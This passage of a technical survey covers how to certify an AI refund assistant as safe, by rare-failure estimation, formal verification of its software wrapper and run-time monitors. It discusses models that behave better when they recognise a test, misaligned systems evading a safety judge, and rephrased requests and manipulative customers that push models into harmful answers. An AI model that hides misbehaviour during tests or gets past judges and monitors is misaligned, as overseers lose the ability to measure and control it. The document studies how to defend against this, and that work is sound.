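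All of these figures depend on what Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call the *transport assumption*, that success chances measured in tests are at least as high as those in deployment. For their bound, this must hold after every possible history, not just on average. Suppose one campaign in ten uses an approach that always works, and the other nine use one that never works. An evaluator who tests each milestone in fresh campaigns will measure a 10% success rate at each. For two milestones the product is 1%, but the real chance of completing both is 10%, because a campaign that passes the first is certain to pass the second. The bound also requires that the agent can't skip a milestone or reach the goal by another route.

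The tests don't check any of this. There is some reason to worry, because Højmark and colleagues reported in 2024 that estimates built from milestones can understate how often agents complete the whole task.

### Estimating rare failures from fewer runs

Test runs with no failures put an upper limit on the risk but don't show how far below that limit the real risk lies. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) makes this point about comparing two versions of a model. Two thousand runs of each typically produce no failures, so the comparison can't show whether the newer version is safer.

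Some models that look safe in small tests still fail occasionally. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to five safety-trained open models. Llama 3.1 8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it gave only its single most likely answer to each. When it answered each request 10,000 times with ordinary random sampling, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests. For Olmo 3 7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

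To measure such rates with fewer samples, they use importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activations to produce an unsafe version $q$, which fails more often, and correct for the alteration afterwards. If $\pi(x)$ is the original model's probability of giving the answer $x$, and $h(x)$ is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise, the estimate from $n$ answers sampled from $q$ is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\pi(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\, h(x_i)$$

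Suppose the unsafe version fails in 20% of runs, and each failing answer is 10,000 times less likely under the original model. The original's failure rate is then 20% divided by 10,000, or 0.002%. Angell and colleagues matched the results of direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate risks of around one in 10,000 from 500 answers. Five hundred answers with no failures from the original model would only have shown that the risk was probably below 0.6%.

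This estimate can be far too low without any sign of it, which is a problem for a certifier. Suppose the assistant can fail in two ways, one with a chance of one in a million and the other one in 10,000. If the unsafe version often fails in the first way and hardly ever in the second, most tests will give an estimate of about one in a million, which is a hundred times too low. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, call this problem under-coverage. Their method retrains the model's weights to produce the failure and penalizes changes that make the correction unstable. They tested it on events as rare as one in a billion. For the rarest events, it was on average over 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, with training included. However, with 128 samples per estimate from GPT-2, a small model from 2019, the 95th-percentile error averaged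 1.2 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 16.

Longer tasks make the correction harder. It multiplies one ratio per token (a word or part of a word), so small mismatches compound over a long session. Yang and colleagues used models with at most 2.6 billion parameters, and Angell and colleagues used single questions with no tools. Extending either method to a refund session would also require a simulated customer. Both methods need access to the model's weights, which a shop that rents a model from another company doesn't have.

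Other methods avoid the altered model. The method in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) samples only from the original model, but repeatedly shifts its sampling effort towards partial answers that seem likely to end in failure. The method in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) needs only prompts and replies. It raises a severity threshold in steps and multiplies the chances of passing each one, so three steps with a one in ten chance each give one in 1,000. This works for failures that vary in degree, such as a reply that runs on far too long. An unverified refund either happens or doesn't, so a shop would first have to devise a measure of how close a session came to one.

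#### Forecasting from the riskiest inputs

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, predict what will happen with many queries from tests on a few. For each test query, they measure the probability $p$ that the model shows the unwanted behaviour, and convert it to a score $\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that for large scores the fraction $S(\psi)$ of queries with a score above $\psi$ follows

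$$\ln S(\psi) = a\psi + b$$

The method fits this line to the ten highest scores and extends it. Testing 1,000 queries gives the score of the riskiest query in a thousand, and the extended line predicts the score of the riskiest in 100,000.

In tests on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, the forecast of the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000 queries was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time. A shop could use such a forecast to decide whether to keep testing, but a limit that is too low this often can't support a 95% certificate. The method also needs ten queries whose probabilities are above zero. For most experiments, Jones and colleagues read the probability of a specific harmful answer directly from the model. If a shop can only run sessions and all of them are clean, it has no points to fit the line to.

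#### Lower bounds

Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, bound the probability that a model gives a harmful answer to one fixed prompt. They treat the possible answers as a tree that branches at every token, search the branches most likely to turn harmful, and add up the probabilities of the harmful answers they find. The true probability includes all of these answers, so the sum is a lower bound on it, however poor the search. Unlike the limits above, which hold only at a given confidence level, this bound is certain.

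This lower bound can't certify safety by itself. In one experiment, they asked Phi-4, an open model from Microsoft, for the ingredients of an explosive and counted an answer as harmful if it named any of three chemicals. With a budget of 1,000 tokens, the lower bound was at most $3 \times 10^{-14}$. Direct sampling with the same budget found no harmful answers, but it produced so few answers that the Clopper–Pearson upper limit on the probability of a harmful one was about 26%. The true probability could lie anywhere between these bounds. A certifier can refuse a certificate if the lower bound is above the allowed risk. If the bound is tiny, the model may be safe or the search may have missed harmful answers.

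### Whether test sessions resemble real ones

Every limit so far describes the sessions that the certifier sampled. To apply one to next month's customers, the shop needs the transport assumption for the assistant as a whole, which is that it fails at least as often in tests as in deployment. Testing more sessions of the same kind doesn't make that assumption more likely to be true.

Independence can fail without anyone noticing. Suppose the shop gets its 3,000 clean sessions by running 60 scripted customers 50 times each. If some kinds of customer always trigger the fault and others never do, the repeats add nothing, and the shop has only 60 independent clean results. The upper limit on the share of customers who trigger the fault is then about 5% instead of 0.1%. Tests run under the same conditions can also miss the same fault. If the identity service returns its results in an unusual format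 one day in ten, and this confuses the assistant, a shop that runs all its tests on a single day has a 90% chance of missing the problem. The shop can write a new customer for each session, spread the tests over many days and feed the assistant odd tool results, but it still can't test a condition that nobody has thought of and that hasn't yet occurred.

#### Representative users

Two people can run the same program and see very different failure rates because one gives it more of the inputs that trigger a fault. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) concludes that a reliability figure has to specify the intended use. Automatically generated test prompts may differ greatly from what customers write. Eshra and colleagues say that their probabilities hold for an artificial distribution of prompts and aren't estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in deployment.

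Stratified sampling, which tests each type of customer separately, protects against a wrong guess about the mix of customers. Suppose the shop expects 2% of customers to try to manipulate the assistant, so only 60 of its 3,000 test sessions involve manipulation. If the share turns out to be 20%, the upper limit rises from 0.1% per session to about 1%. If the shop had tested 1,500 sessions of each type, the limit would be about 0.2% whatever the mix, but that is twice as high as the limit it would have had without stratifying if its guess was right. *SCARCE* (2026) handles the mix similarly, by estimating the risk per turn for a stated fraction of hostile users. Neither approach helps with a type of customer who is missing from the list.

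Old conversations are another source of realistic tests. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes deployment simulation, an OpenAI method in which a new model writes the next reply in past conversations with identifying details removed. OpenAI can then compare the predicted rates of misbehaviour with the rates after release. The paper reports that, in a study of GPT-5.4, the method predicted the direction of change 92% of the time for categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. This comparison is a useful check on the transport assumption, and few other methods offer one. But predicting that a rate will rise is much easier than showing that it is below one in 20,000, and Eshra and colleagues point out that the method loses precision for rare events.

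This kind of testing is also weakest on tool use, where a refund assistant most needs it. Replaying a session that used tools means reconstructing the order database as it was at the time. Nubank's simulation replaces any tool that makes changes with a stand-in that returns plausible answers, so it doesn't test delays, stored data or side effects. A shop could run fewer sessions on a full copy of its payment system, and keep checking real sessions after release.

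#### Models that can tell a test from real use

If a model behaves better whenever it recognizes a test, a clean record may provide very little evidence about its behaviour in real use. Suppose it recognizes 90% of test sessions and never misbehaves in those. Then only 300 of 3,000 clean sessions are informative, and the upper limit on its rate of misbehaviour in real use is 1% instead of 0.1%. If it recognizes every test, the sessions provide no upper limit.

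Replaying real conversations should make tests harder to recognize. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* goes further and reports that the model doesn't realize it is being tested. That seems too strong as a general claim, particularly for assistants with tools, since a stand-in database that returns oddly tidy records could reveal the test. The shop could try to measure the problem by asking the model to sort real sessions from simulated ones. If it can't, that is somewhat reassuring, although the model may be better at noticing a test unprompted than at sorting sessions when asked.

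#### The judge of failure

For the refund rule, the judge is a short program that compares the payment log with the identity checks. Many other rules need a person or another language model to decide whether a reply was harmful, and a failure that the judge misses is not recorded. *C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026) gives an upper bound on a model's risk, but it defines risk by the score of a separate model that rates each reply for safety. Harmful replies that the separate model rates as safe therefore don't count toward the risk.

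A certifier can plant known failures among the test sessions and count how many the judge flags. If it flags all 30, the certifier can be 95% confident that it catches at least 90% of failures like these. The upper limit of 0.1% then becomes about 0.11%, with overall confidence of 90%, since either test could mislead. An imperfect judge therefore raises the limit only slightly if the real failures resemble the planted ones. Subtle failures are a bigger problem, because people tend to plant obvious ones. Angell and colleagues also warn that a capable misaligned system could produce harmful behaviour that evades the judge.

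#### Adversaries who adapt

A customer who wants an unearned refund will look for wording that works. Even rephrasing that isn't meant as an attack can greatly raise the risk. Angell and colleagues had another model rephrase each harmful request 25 times, and for one request to Phi-4, the estimated chance of a harmful answer rose from $5 \times 10^{-12}$ to $1.5 \times 10^{-3}$. Testing only the original wording would have missed this 300-million-fold increase. Sharing a successful wording online can also change the risk for every later session. Jones and colleagues leave such adaptation out of their forecasts.

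The usual reply is stress testing, in which people or programs search for inputs that make the assistant fail. This finds faults that random sampling would almost never reach, and the shop can then fix them. But it doesn't give a failure rate, because the testers choose inputs to cause failures and customers will choose theirs differently. If the testers find nothing, the shop can put an upper limit on how often those testers would succeed with the same time and tools. The limit doesn't cover a more skilled attacker or a technique published after the test. To cover those, the shop has to prevent the bad state by a means that works whatever the customer writes and whatever the model outputs.

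## Proving that the software around the model blocks bad states

The wrapper can block an improper refund because the model only requests refunds, and the wrapper sends the payment instruction. If the wrapper pays only after a successful identity check, a customer who fails the check gets no money, even if they talk the model into requesting a refund. The certifier has to show that the wrapper behaves this way in every run. This is much easier than showing something similar about the model, because the wrapper follows fixed rules.

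### Checking up to a limit, or proving an invariant

A simplified refund session with one customer needs three yes-or-no variables. The wrapper keeps a flag $c$, which it should set to true only after a successful identity check. The variable $v$ is true if the log contains a successful check, and $b$ is true if the log contains a refund with no successful check before it, which is the bad state. All three start as false. The flag and the log are separate because the wrapper bases its decisions on the flag, while the certificate is about the log.

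| Event | What the wrapper does | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Identity check succeeds | Sets the flag | $c$ and $v$ become true |
| Identity check fails | Nothing | None |
| Model requests a refund, $c$ true | Pays | $b$ becomes true if $v$ is false |
| Model requests a refund, $c$ false | Refuses | None |
| Model requests anything else | Carries it out | None |

One way to check this machine is *bounded model checking*, which asks whether any run of at most $T$ steps reaches a bad state. It writes the question as a single formula:

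$$\mathit{Init}(s_0) \;\wedge\; \bigwedge_{i=0}^{T-1} \mathit{Step}(s_i, s_{i+1}) \;\wedge\; \bigvee_{i=0}^{T} b(s_i)$$

The formula is true when $s_0$ is a starting state, each state follows from the one before by a row of the table, and $b$ is true in at least one state. A solver looks for values that make the formula true. If it finds some, they describe a run that reaches a bad state, and the certifier can replay it. If the solver shows that there are none, no run of up to $T$ steps reaches a bad state. Four things can happen at each step (a successful check, a failed check, a refund request or another request), so there are about $10^{30}$ sequences of 50 steps. The solver can still cover them all, because it rules out large groups of sequences at once.

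For this machine and $T = 50$, the solver would find no bad run. But suppose the identity service often times out, and a programmer adds a fallback that sets $c$ to true after $k$ time-outs so that customers don't get stuck. The shortest bad run is now $k$ time-outs followed by a refund request. The solver finds this run at step 4 if $k$ is 3, but finds nothing within 50 steps if $k$ is 60.

That answer is correct if the count of time-outs restarts with each session, since a session has at most 50 tool calls. But if the wrapper keeps one count for all sessions, 60 time-outs can build up over an afternoon, and the next refund goes out without a check. The bounded check would have to run to 50,000 steps to cover the whole certificate, and the formula would be a thousand times longer.

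The alternative is to prove an *invariant*, a condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves. The obvious candidate is "$b$ is false", but the proof fails. From a state in which $c$ is true while $v$ and $b$ are false, a refund request makes $b$ true. The original wrapper never gets into that state, but "$b$ is false" doesn't rule it out. The proof needs a stronger condition, which also says that the flag is never set without a successful check in the log:

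$$I:\quad \neg b \;\wedge\; (c \rightarrow v)$$

$I$ holds at the start, when all three variables are false. A successful check makes $c$ and $v$ true together, so $I$ still holds. If the model requests a refund while $c$ is true, $v$ is also true, so $b$ stays false. The other events change nothing. Every step therefore preserves $I$, and $b$ is false after any number of steps.

With the fallback, the proof fails for every value of $k$, because the last time-out makes $c$ true while $v$ may still be false. The prover detects this by checking a single step.

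The bounded check establishes $\Box_{\le T}\neg\mathit{bad}$ for one value of $T$. The invariant establishes $\Box\neg\mathit{bad}$, which implies the bounded promise for every $T$. As the shop grows, covering more sessions takes more clean tests, but the invariant proof stays the same.

This proof requires somebody to find an invariant, and a failed attempt doesn't show that the software is unsafe, as the first candidate here demonstrates. A bounded check doesn't need an invariant, and the bad runs it finds are real runs of the state machine. It makes sense to run the bounded check first, to find mistakes with little effort, and then to look for an invariant.

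Researchers have applied both methods to AI agents. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a bounded check of a layer that connects a model to its tools. The formal description of this layer labels each message by confidentiality and uses the labels to state rules, such as that the e-mail tool must never receive unrelated private information. A program called the Alloy Analyzer explores every run up to a fixed length. The paper concludes that this eliminates unsafe flows of information, but the result covers only flows that fit within that length.

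*Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (2026) instead uses induction to prove that no finite run reaches an unsafe state. The proof holds even if the model is adversarial, because a solver checks each action before it takes effect. It assumes, among other things, that the system correctly translates what the agent intends into formal terms. This is a strong assumption for an agent that writes free text, but a weaker one for a refund assistant, because "refund customer 812" is already a structured request.

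### Treating the model as able to output anything

The refund proof covered every possible request at every step, including a thousand refund requests in a row, so it didn't depend on what the model was likely to do. Program verifiers have a standard way to express this, called *havoc*. The programmer declares a procedure that returns an action but leaves its body empty, so the verifier treats every value of the declared type as a possible result.

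The proof therefore covers a careless model, a model that a customer has manipulated, and a model that behaves well only when it detects a test. Unlike a record of test sessions, it also remains valid if the shop switches models but keeps the same wrapper.

Moon and Varshney (2026) build a general method on this idea in a workshop paper, *Containment Verification*. They start with *typed actions*, a fixed list of requests the wrapper accepts. For the refund assistant, the list might be "look up order", "check identity", "issue refund", "close case" and "hand over to staff", each with its details. The proof covers every value on this list, so a short and specific list gives a strong guarantee. If the list includes "run any command", the guarantee is only as strong as the restrictions on those commands.

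They then separate the action from the *boundary event*, the effect that leaves the wrapper. For example, a refund request is an action, and the payment instruction is a boundary event. If the wrapper refuses a request, the proof records an event with no effect. The safety rule is a condition $\Pi(s, a, e, s')$ on the state before the step, the action, the event and the state after it. For the refund rule, $\Pi$ requires that if $e$ is a payment to a customer, then $s$ shows that the customer has passed the check.

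#### Matching the specification and the implementation

A real wrapper has far more detail than the table above, such as session records, stored results and retries. Moon and Varshney therefore use two state machines. The specification $M$ is small enough for a person to read. For refunds, it could consist of the set of customers who have passed the check and a rule that only they can receive money. The implementation $I$ describes what the code does. To connect the two, the prover defines which states of $M$ match which states of $I$, and likewise for events. The implementation *refines* the specification if three conditions hold:

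1. The two starting states match.
2. Whenever two states match and the implementation takes a step, the specification can take a step with the same action that produces a matching event and leads to a matching state.
3. If the step in the specification obeys its safety rule, the matching step in the implementation obeys its own.

If the specification is safe for every possible sequence of actions and the implementation refines it, the soundness theorem guarantees that every step of the implementation is safe, whichever model is used.

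For any run of the implementation, the proof is another induction, with the invariant that the two machines are in matching states. Their starting states match. By the second condition, the specification can copy each step of the implementation using the same model actions. The resulting run of the specification is safe because the specification is safe for all sequences of actions. By the third condition, each step of the implementation is therefore safe too.

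#### The proof for PocketFlow

Moon and Varshney applied the method to PocketFlow, a very small open-source framework for building agents. Each agent is a graph, and the software chooses the next node based on the action the current node returns. The proof covers an interface with four kinds of action. Under the safety rule, the agent can read files only inside its workspace, call only tools on an approved list, and take only a limited number of steps, similar to the refund assistant's cap of 50 tool calls.

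The proof was written in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and the verified code was compiled into Python. Language models wrote most of it. An automated pipeline using two Claude models produced the specification, the description of the implementation and the proof, and revised the proof whenever Dafny rejected it. Using a language model to write a proof is fairly safe because Dafny rejects incorrect proofs, but Dafny can't check whether a specification matches what people meant.

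The pipeline has several safeguards against bad specifications. The step that writes the safety property has no access to the code, so the property cannot just restate what the code already does. Dafny must then be able to parse each specification, and the proof must fail both when the pipeline removes the substance of the invariant and when a language model inserts a plausible mistake.

Moon and Varshney ran the pipeline four times on two workflows, an agent that reads files and one that retrieves documents to answer questions. Dafny accepted every final proof, taking between 1.2 and 2.5 seconds for each path through the graph. This shows the method works on a small framework with a narrow interface. They say the next test is larger frameworks with dozens of kinds of action.

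Moon and Varshney's most useful finding for a certifier is a specification that passed all three checks although one of its clauses restricted nothing. The document-retrieval agent may open only approved documents, but the template for the safety rule had a field for tool calls and none for documents. Without access to the code, the pipeline described opening a document as a kind of tool call, so the clause still restricted something. With access, it treated documents as separate and left the list of tool calls empty. The clause "every tool call is on the approved list" was then true because there were no tool calls, and nothing restricted which documents the agent opened.

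The checks missed this because they tested other parts of the proof. Moon and Varshney propose also checking that each clause applies to something in at least one reachable state. This is similar to counting how often a rule's trigger occurs in a log, and the shop should do both.

### What the proof leaves to trust

The theorem is about a mathematical description of the wrapper. The certificate is about money leaving a real account, so several other things have to be true:

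| What the certifier must trust | How it could fail for the refund assistant |
|---|---|
| Every outside effect passes through the wrapper | Another tool on the same server holds the payment password |
| The rule covers every bad state | The assistant can also give away money as vouchers |
| Terms in the proof match real events | The proof counts a check that returned "no match" as successful |
| Dafny and its compiler are correct | The compiled program pays where the verified code refuses |
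| The runtime and hardware behave as the proof assumes | The software handles two requests at once, and pays one customer after reading the other's flag |

Moon and Varshney call the first of these effect exclusivity, and it is probably the easiest to get wrong, since companies keep adding tools. The shop can enforce it outside the proof by giving only the wrapper the payment credentials, so the payment service rejects requests from anything else. Moon and Varshney also recommend running the agent in a sandbox, which restricts what the program can reach on its computer. Sandboxes have faults too, and the paper cites a Linux kernel flaw, disclosed in April 2026, that had let ordinary programs gain full control of the computer for nearly a decade.

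If all five hold, the risk of an unverified refund is zero. The proof doesn't show how likely they are to hold, so it can't by itself support a figure such as "at most 5%". Tests can provide some evidence, and they are much quicker to run now that the promise no longer depends on the model. The shop can send thousands of refund requests a minute for unverified customers straight to the wrapper and check whether any are paid. The tests should include difficult cases, such as simultaneous requests and a payment service that responds late.

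#### An assistant that does nothing

The proof also succeeds for a wrapper that refuses every request, because the variables $c$, $v$ and $b$ stay false forever and the invariant holds. In Moon and Varshney's terms, every event has no effect, and no such event breaks the rule. Their tests of the compiled program have the same gap. They sent it a mixture of permitted and forbidden actions and confirmed that it recorded only permitted ones, but a program that recorded nothing would also pass.

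The safety proof covers every possible model, including one that never requests a refund or closes a case. This makes the safety result strong, but completion can't be proved this way, because that proof needs some assumption that the model makes progress.

The certifier should at least check that the wrapper lets legitimate refunds through. One way is to run the bounded check with the opposite goal, so that the solver searches for a run in which a customer passes the check and receives the money. If no such run exists, the wrapper is safe only because it blocks every legitimate refund.

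### Verifying something other than the wrapper

Other projects use the language of formal verification but prove properties of different objects, so a certifier has to check what each proof covers.

#### AgentVerify

*AgentVerify* (2026), a preprint without peer review, starts from a similar idea. It represents the orchestration layer (the software that passes requests between the model, its memory, its tools and people) as a state machine and treats the language model as an unpredictable component inside it. The system has 23 templates for rules in temporal logic, and the state machine for the agent in the study has about 120 states.

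In principle, this would allow a model checker to examine every run. The evaluation only tested whether each method could tell if a recorded run contained a violation. The runs came from an agent based on GPT-4-turbo in 15 invented scenarios of 8 to 42 steps. The results therefore don't show that the agent will avoid violations in future runs.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Temporal-logic analysis of the finished log | 86.67% |
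| Simple conditions before and after each action | 80.00% |
| Hand-written rules checked at each step | 46.67% |
| Learned text classifier | 13.33% |
| Temporal-logic monitor during the run | 6.67% |

The top two methods differ by the equivalent of one scenario out of 15, which is not statistically significant ($p = 0.43$). A shop with simple rules might do as well with simple conditions. The monitor at the bottom of the table failed because it checked only a limited number of steps ahead, and the violations in the harder scenarios took longer to unfold. It missed every violation that the annotators had labelled catastrophic. A bounded check fails in the same way if its bound is too small.

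Dantas and colleagues rate the study as having a high risk of bias. They describe more informative results from AgentProof, which checks an agent's workflow graph before it runs. Of 18 workflows, 27% had structural defects, and 55% broke a rule requiring human approval. Such a check covers every path through the graph, but developers must fix the graph in advance, and most deployed agents choose their next steps as they run.

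#### VeriGuard

In *VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025), a language model reads a security rule in plain English and writes a short Python program that decides whether to allow an action. The model also writes the formal conditions that the program should meet. The Nagini verifier then either proves that the program meets them or reports an error so the model can try again. While the agent runs, the program checks each action before it happens.

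The proof covers the program but not its inputs, which a second call to a language model fills in after reading the agent's text. For example, a program might allow a refund only if the input "identity verified" is true. If a customer writes "your colleague verified me this morning" and the language model fills in "true", the program allows the refund even though the proof holds. The invariant above avoids this because the wrapper sets its own flag from the identity service's answer. A shop could use VeriGuard's method more safely by filling in the inputs with ordinary code wherever possible.

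Miculicich and colleagues tested VeriGuard on a benchmark of attacks against agents, using four language models. Without a defence, attacks succeeded about half the time or more on average. No attacks succeeded under VeriGuard, or under a simpler defence in which a language model judged each action without a program or proof. But agents completed more of their tasks under VeriGuard. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, they completed 63%, compared with 40% under the simpler defence.

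They also added the parts of the system one at a time, and they report that the attack success rate had already fallen to zero before they added formal verification. The benchmark therefore gives no evidence that the proof stopped any attacks. The proof might still stop rare attacks that the benchmark doesn't include, which is the usual reason for wanting one.

On a test of forbidden web actions, VeriGuard caught 100% with one of the three models tested and 99% with the other two. With those two, about 1% of forbidden actions got past a program that was supposed to be backed by a proof. The likely causes are a wrong rule or a wrong input, since the proof rules out neither. Miculicich and colleagues acknowledge that a person must confirm that the generated conditions match the user's intention.

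#### Verified plans

A proof can also cover an agent's plan. In *Soteria*, He, Desai and colleagues (2026) have the agent write a structured plan, which a verifier checks against the rules before the agent calls any tool. They report no violations across several benchmarks, and 1.7 times the task success of the best alternatives. A finite plan is easier to check than a wrapper that must handle any sequence of actions, but every plan needs a new proof. Dantas and colleagues found that existing verified systems handle between 5 and 30 actions, fewer than the 50 that a refund session allows. An invariant has no such limit, because the prover considers one step at a time.

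### Why the proofs stop at the words

All these proofs concern things that software can check, such as which tool the model called and with what details. Suppose the assistant tells a customer that the shop accepts returns for 90 days, when the limit is 30. The wrapper receives a "send message" action with some text in it. To block the message, it would have to work out what the text means and compare that with the policy. Moon and Varshney exclude truthfulness, deception and manipulation from their method for this reason. A wrapper that can prevent an unverified refund still can't stop the assistant from giving bad advice about whether to ask for one.

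The proof can cover some of the assistant's statements if the shop doesn't let the model word them. If the only way to announce a refund is a fixed sentence that the wrapper fills in from the payment log, the announcement will always match the log. This works for amounts and dates, but not for explaining why a particular customer isn't entitled to a refund, which is where a language model is most useful.

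Tools such as α,β-CROWN can prove properties of neural networks, but only of networks far smaller than a commercial language model. A typical result is that an image classifier gives the same answer for every picture that differs only slightly from a given one. The tool starts from limits on the input and calculates limits on the values in each layer. A language model's inputs and outputs are also harder to specify. The conversations in which the customer has not proved their identity include texts of any length in any language, so they don't form a small region around one example. Nobody has a formula that picks out the misleading replies, either.

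The 13.33% result in *AgentVerify* isn't good evidence that verifying a neural network directly is intractable, though the paper presents it as confirmation. The method was a small language model trained on 200 logs to recognize violations, and the paper acknowledges that this doesn't represent the state of the art in neural-network verification. The better reason for pessimism is that no one has directly verified a large language model.

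Another approach is to extract an algorithm from a network and prove properties of the algorithm. The talk *Provably Safe AI*, published by FAR.AI, describes an automated method that extracted a Python program from a network trained to add numbers. The researchers then proved in Dafny that the program adds all numbers correctly, including those outside the training data. The speaker calls this a toy example. The proof applies only to the extracted program, so anyone who wants the guarantee must use that program instead of the network or show separately that the two always agree.

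### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to extend such proofs well beyond software. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes that a verifier should check an AI system's outputs before they affect the world. The verifier would use a world model, which describes mathematically what the outputs could cause, and a safety specification, which defines what must not happen. Developers would have to provide such guarantees above some level of risk or capability. In the refund example, the state machine serves as the world model, and "no refund before a check" is the specification.

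In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) objects that proofs apply to systems of symbols, while the threats people worry about are in the physical world. Engineers used a verification tool to show that certain internal bugs would not make the Perseverance rover's Mars landing software fail, but this did not prove that the rover would land. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes only about 20% of the risk of failure to software. Companies have also spent heavily on verifying parts of self-driving cars, but no car comes with a proof that it won't crash.

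Dickson thinks a sufficiently accurate world model is out of reach for the most serious threats. For example, proving that a DNA sequence can't harm people would seem to require simulating its effects on a human body for years, whereas a leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. Even a perfect model would need measurements of the body's starting state that nobody can make. And a buyer with a valid proof about a machine would still have to check whether the proof describes the machine they bought.

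A commenter on Dickson's post replies that the proposals were narrower than this. One was for a DNA synthesizer that provably can't make certain known pathogens, and proving that doesn't require simulating a human. The commenter seems right on that point. Such a machine would check each request against a list, much as PocketFlow checks tool calls, but it wouldn't block a dangerous sequence that isn't on the list.

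Defenders of the proposal also reply that a world model can be inexact as long as it includes everything that could really happen, even if it also includes much that couldn't. For example, a world model in which the language model can output anything is a poor predictor of the language model's behavior, but every conclusion about safety that follows from it is correct.

They add that a guarantee for a short time can be valuable, because an operator could run a system for a fixed period and shut it down unless it passes verification again. Another design pairs an advanced controller with a simple backup. Before each step, the verifier checks only that the backup could still bring the system to safety after that step. This check looks just a step or two ahead, but it can protect a run of any length because the backup's ability to recover is an invariant. The designers must prove that the backup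 works from every state that counts as recoverable.

Some critics object that advocates use simple, closed systems to argue that guarantees are feasible, but powerful general systems to argue that they are necessary. Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, welcomes using AI to write formally verified software but doesn't consider it a substitute for work on AI safety.

The two sides also disagree about how much AI will help. Dickson expected AI to get better at finding proofs, but didn't expect it to get better at building models and specifications any time soon. The PocketFlow work fits this expectation so far. Language models wrote proofs that Dafny accepted, and the failure that no check caught was in the specification.

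The main disagreement, though, is about whether a world model can include everything that might happen and still permit useful actions. It can for refunds, where the proof covers any customer and any model output, and honest customers still get their money. This is much harder for advice. A world model that includes every way a person might react to a message will include some harmful reaction to almost any message. A verifier that relied on it would have to block nearly everything, so the assistant would be safe only because it did almost nothing. The defenders reply that the specification can be limited to particular harms in a particular setting. This is reasonable, but it gives the shop a guarantee about payments and leaves the quality of the assistant's advice to testing.

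## Enforcing safety while the assistant runs

The refund wrapper is a simple *run-time monitor*, software that watches a run and can block or stop actions. Monitors can enforce many other rules, and a shop can add a monitor to a model it cannot inspect. But a monitor's response can depend only on what has already happened in the run, which limits the rules it can enforce.

### What a monitor can enforce

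Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, studied monitors that can only stop a run. Such a monitor should stop every run that would violate a property $P$ and leave all other runs alone. Suppose it stops a violating run after reading the first $i$ states, including the one the assistant is about to enter. If some continuation of those $i$ states satisfied $P$, the monitor would wrongly stop that run too, because the two runs are identical up to that point. So no continuation can satisfy $P$. Since this holds for every violating run, $P$ is a safety property by Alpern and Schneider's definition. A monitor that can only stop runs can therefore enforce only safety properties.

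Stopping a session can't enforce every safety property, though. "The case is closed within 50 tool calls" is a safety property if we treat a stopped session as repeating its last state forever, but stopping a session while the case is open just makes it fail sooner. Stopping works for the refund rule because a session that ends without a refund satisfies the rule.

Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005), in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, considered monitors that can also hold back actions or insert their own. Suppose a receipt must eventually follow every refund, which is a liveness property. A monitor can hold each refund until the assistant asks to send the receipt, then release both. If the assistant never asks, the customer gets neither, and the property still holds. They proved that this approach works for infinite renewal properties, in which an endless run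 is acceptable exactly when infinitely many of its finite beginnings are. This class includes every safety property and some liveness properties.

Their construction works only if doing nothing is acceptable, since the monitor may hold back every action. Doing nothing satisfies "no refund without a receipt" but not "the case closes correctly", because a customer with a valid claim would still be waiting. The monitor could insert the closing step itself, but it would have to determine what refund is due, which is the assistant's job. Holding actions back can also cause a deadlock. If the assistant needs the refund's confirmation number to write the receipt, it will wait for the refund while the monitor holds the refund until the receipt arrives.

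### Checking the order of tool calls

Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, describe Agent-C, a monitor for rules about the order of an agent's tool calls. It keeps a trace that records, for each call, the tool $T$, its arguments $x$, relevant facts $\sigma$ from the company's database just before the call, and the output $y$. The rule "before calling $A$, the agent must have called $B$" becomes

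$$\forall t:\;\; T_t = A \wedge \varphi_1(x_t,\sigma_t) \;\rightarrow\; \exists t'<t:\; T_{t'} = B \wedge \varphi_2(x_{t'}, y_{t'}, x_t, \sigma_t)$$

The rule covers calls to $A$ that satisfy $\varphi_1$, and it requires an earlier call to $B$ that satisfies $\varphi_2$. In the shop example, $A$ is the refund, $B$ is the identity check, $\varphi_1$ is always true, and $\varphi_2$ requires a successful check of the same customer.

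When the model proposes a call, Agent-C adds it to the trace and uses the Z3 solver to check whether any continuation would satisfy all the rules. If none would, Agent-C rejects the call because it would make a violation unavoidable. If the model's weights are available, Agent-C then goes back to the start of the tool call and samples again, with a penalty on the rejected choice. Otherwise, it has to send the whole prompt again. After a set number of failures, it makes a harmless call that only records an error message for the model to read.

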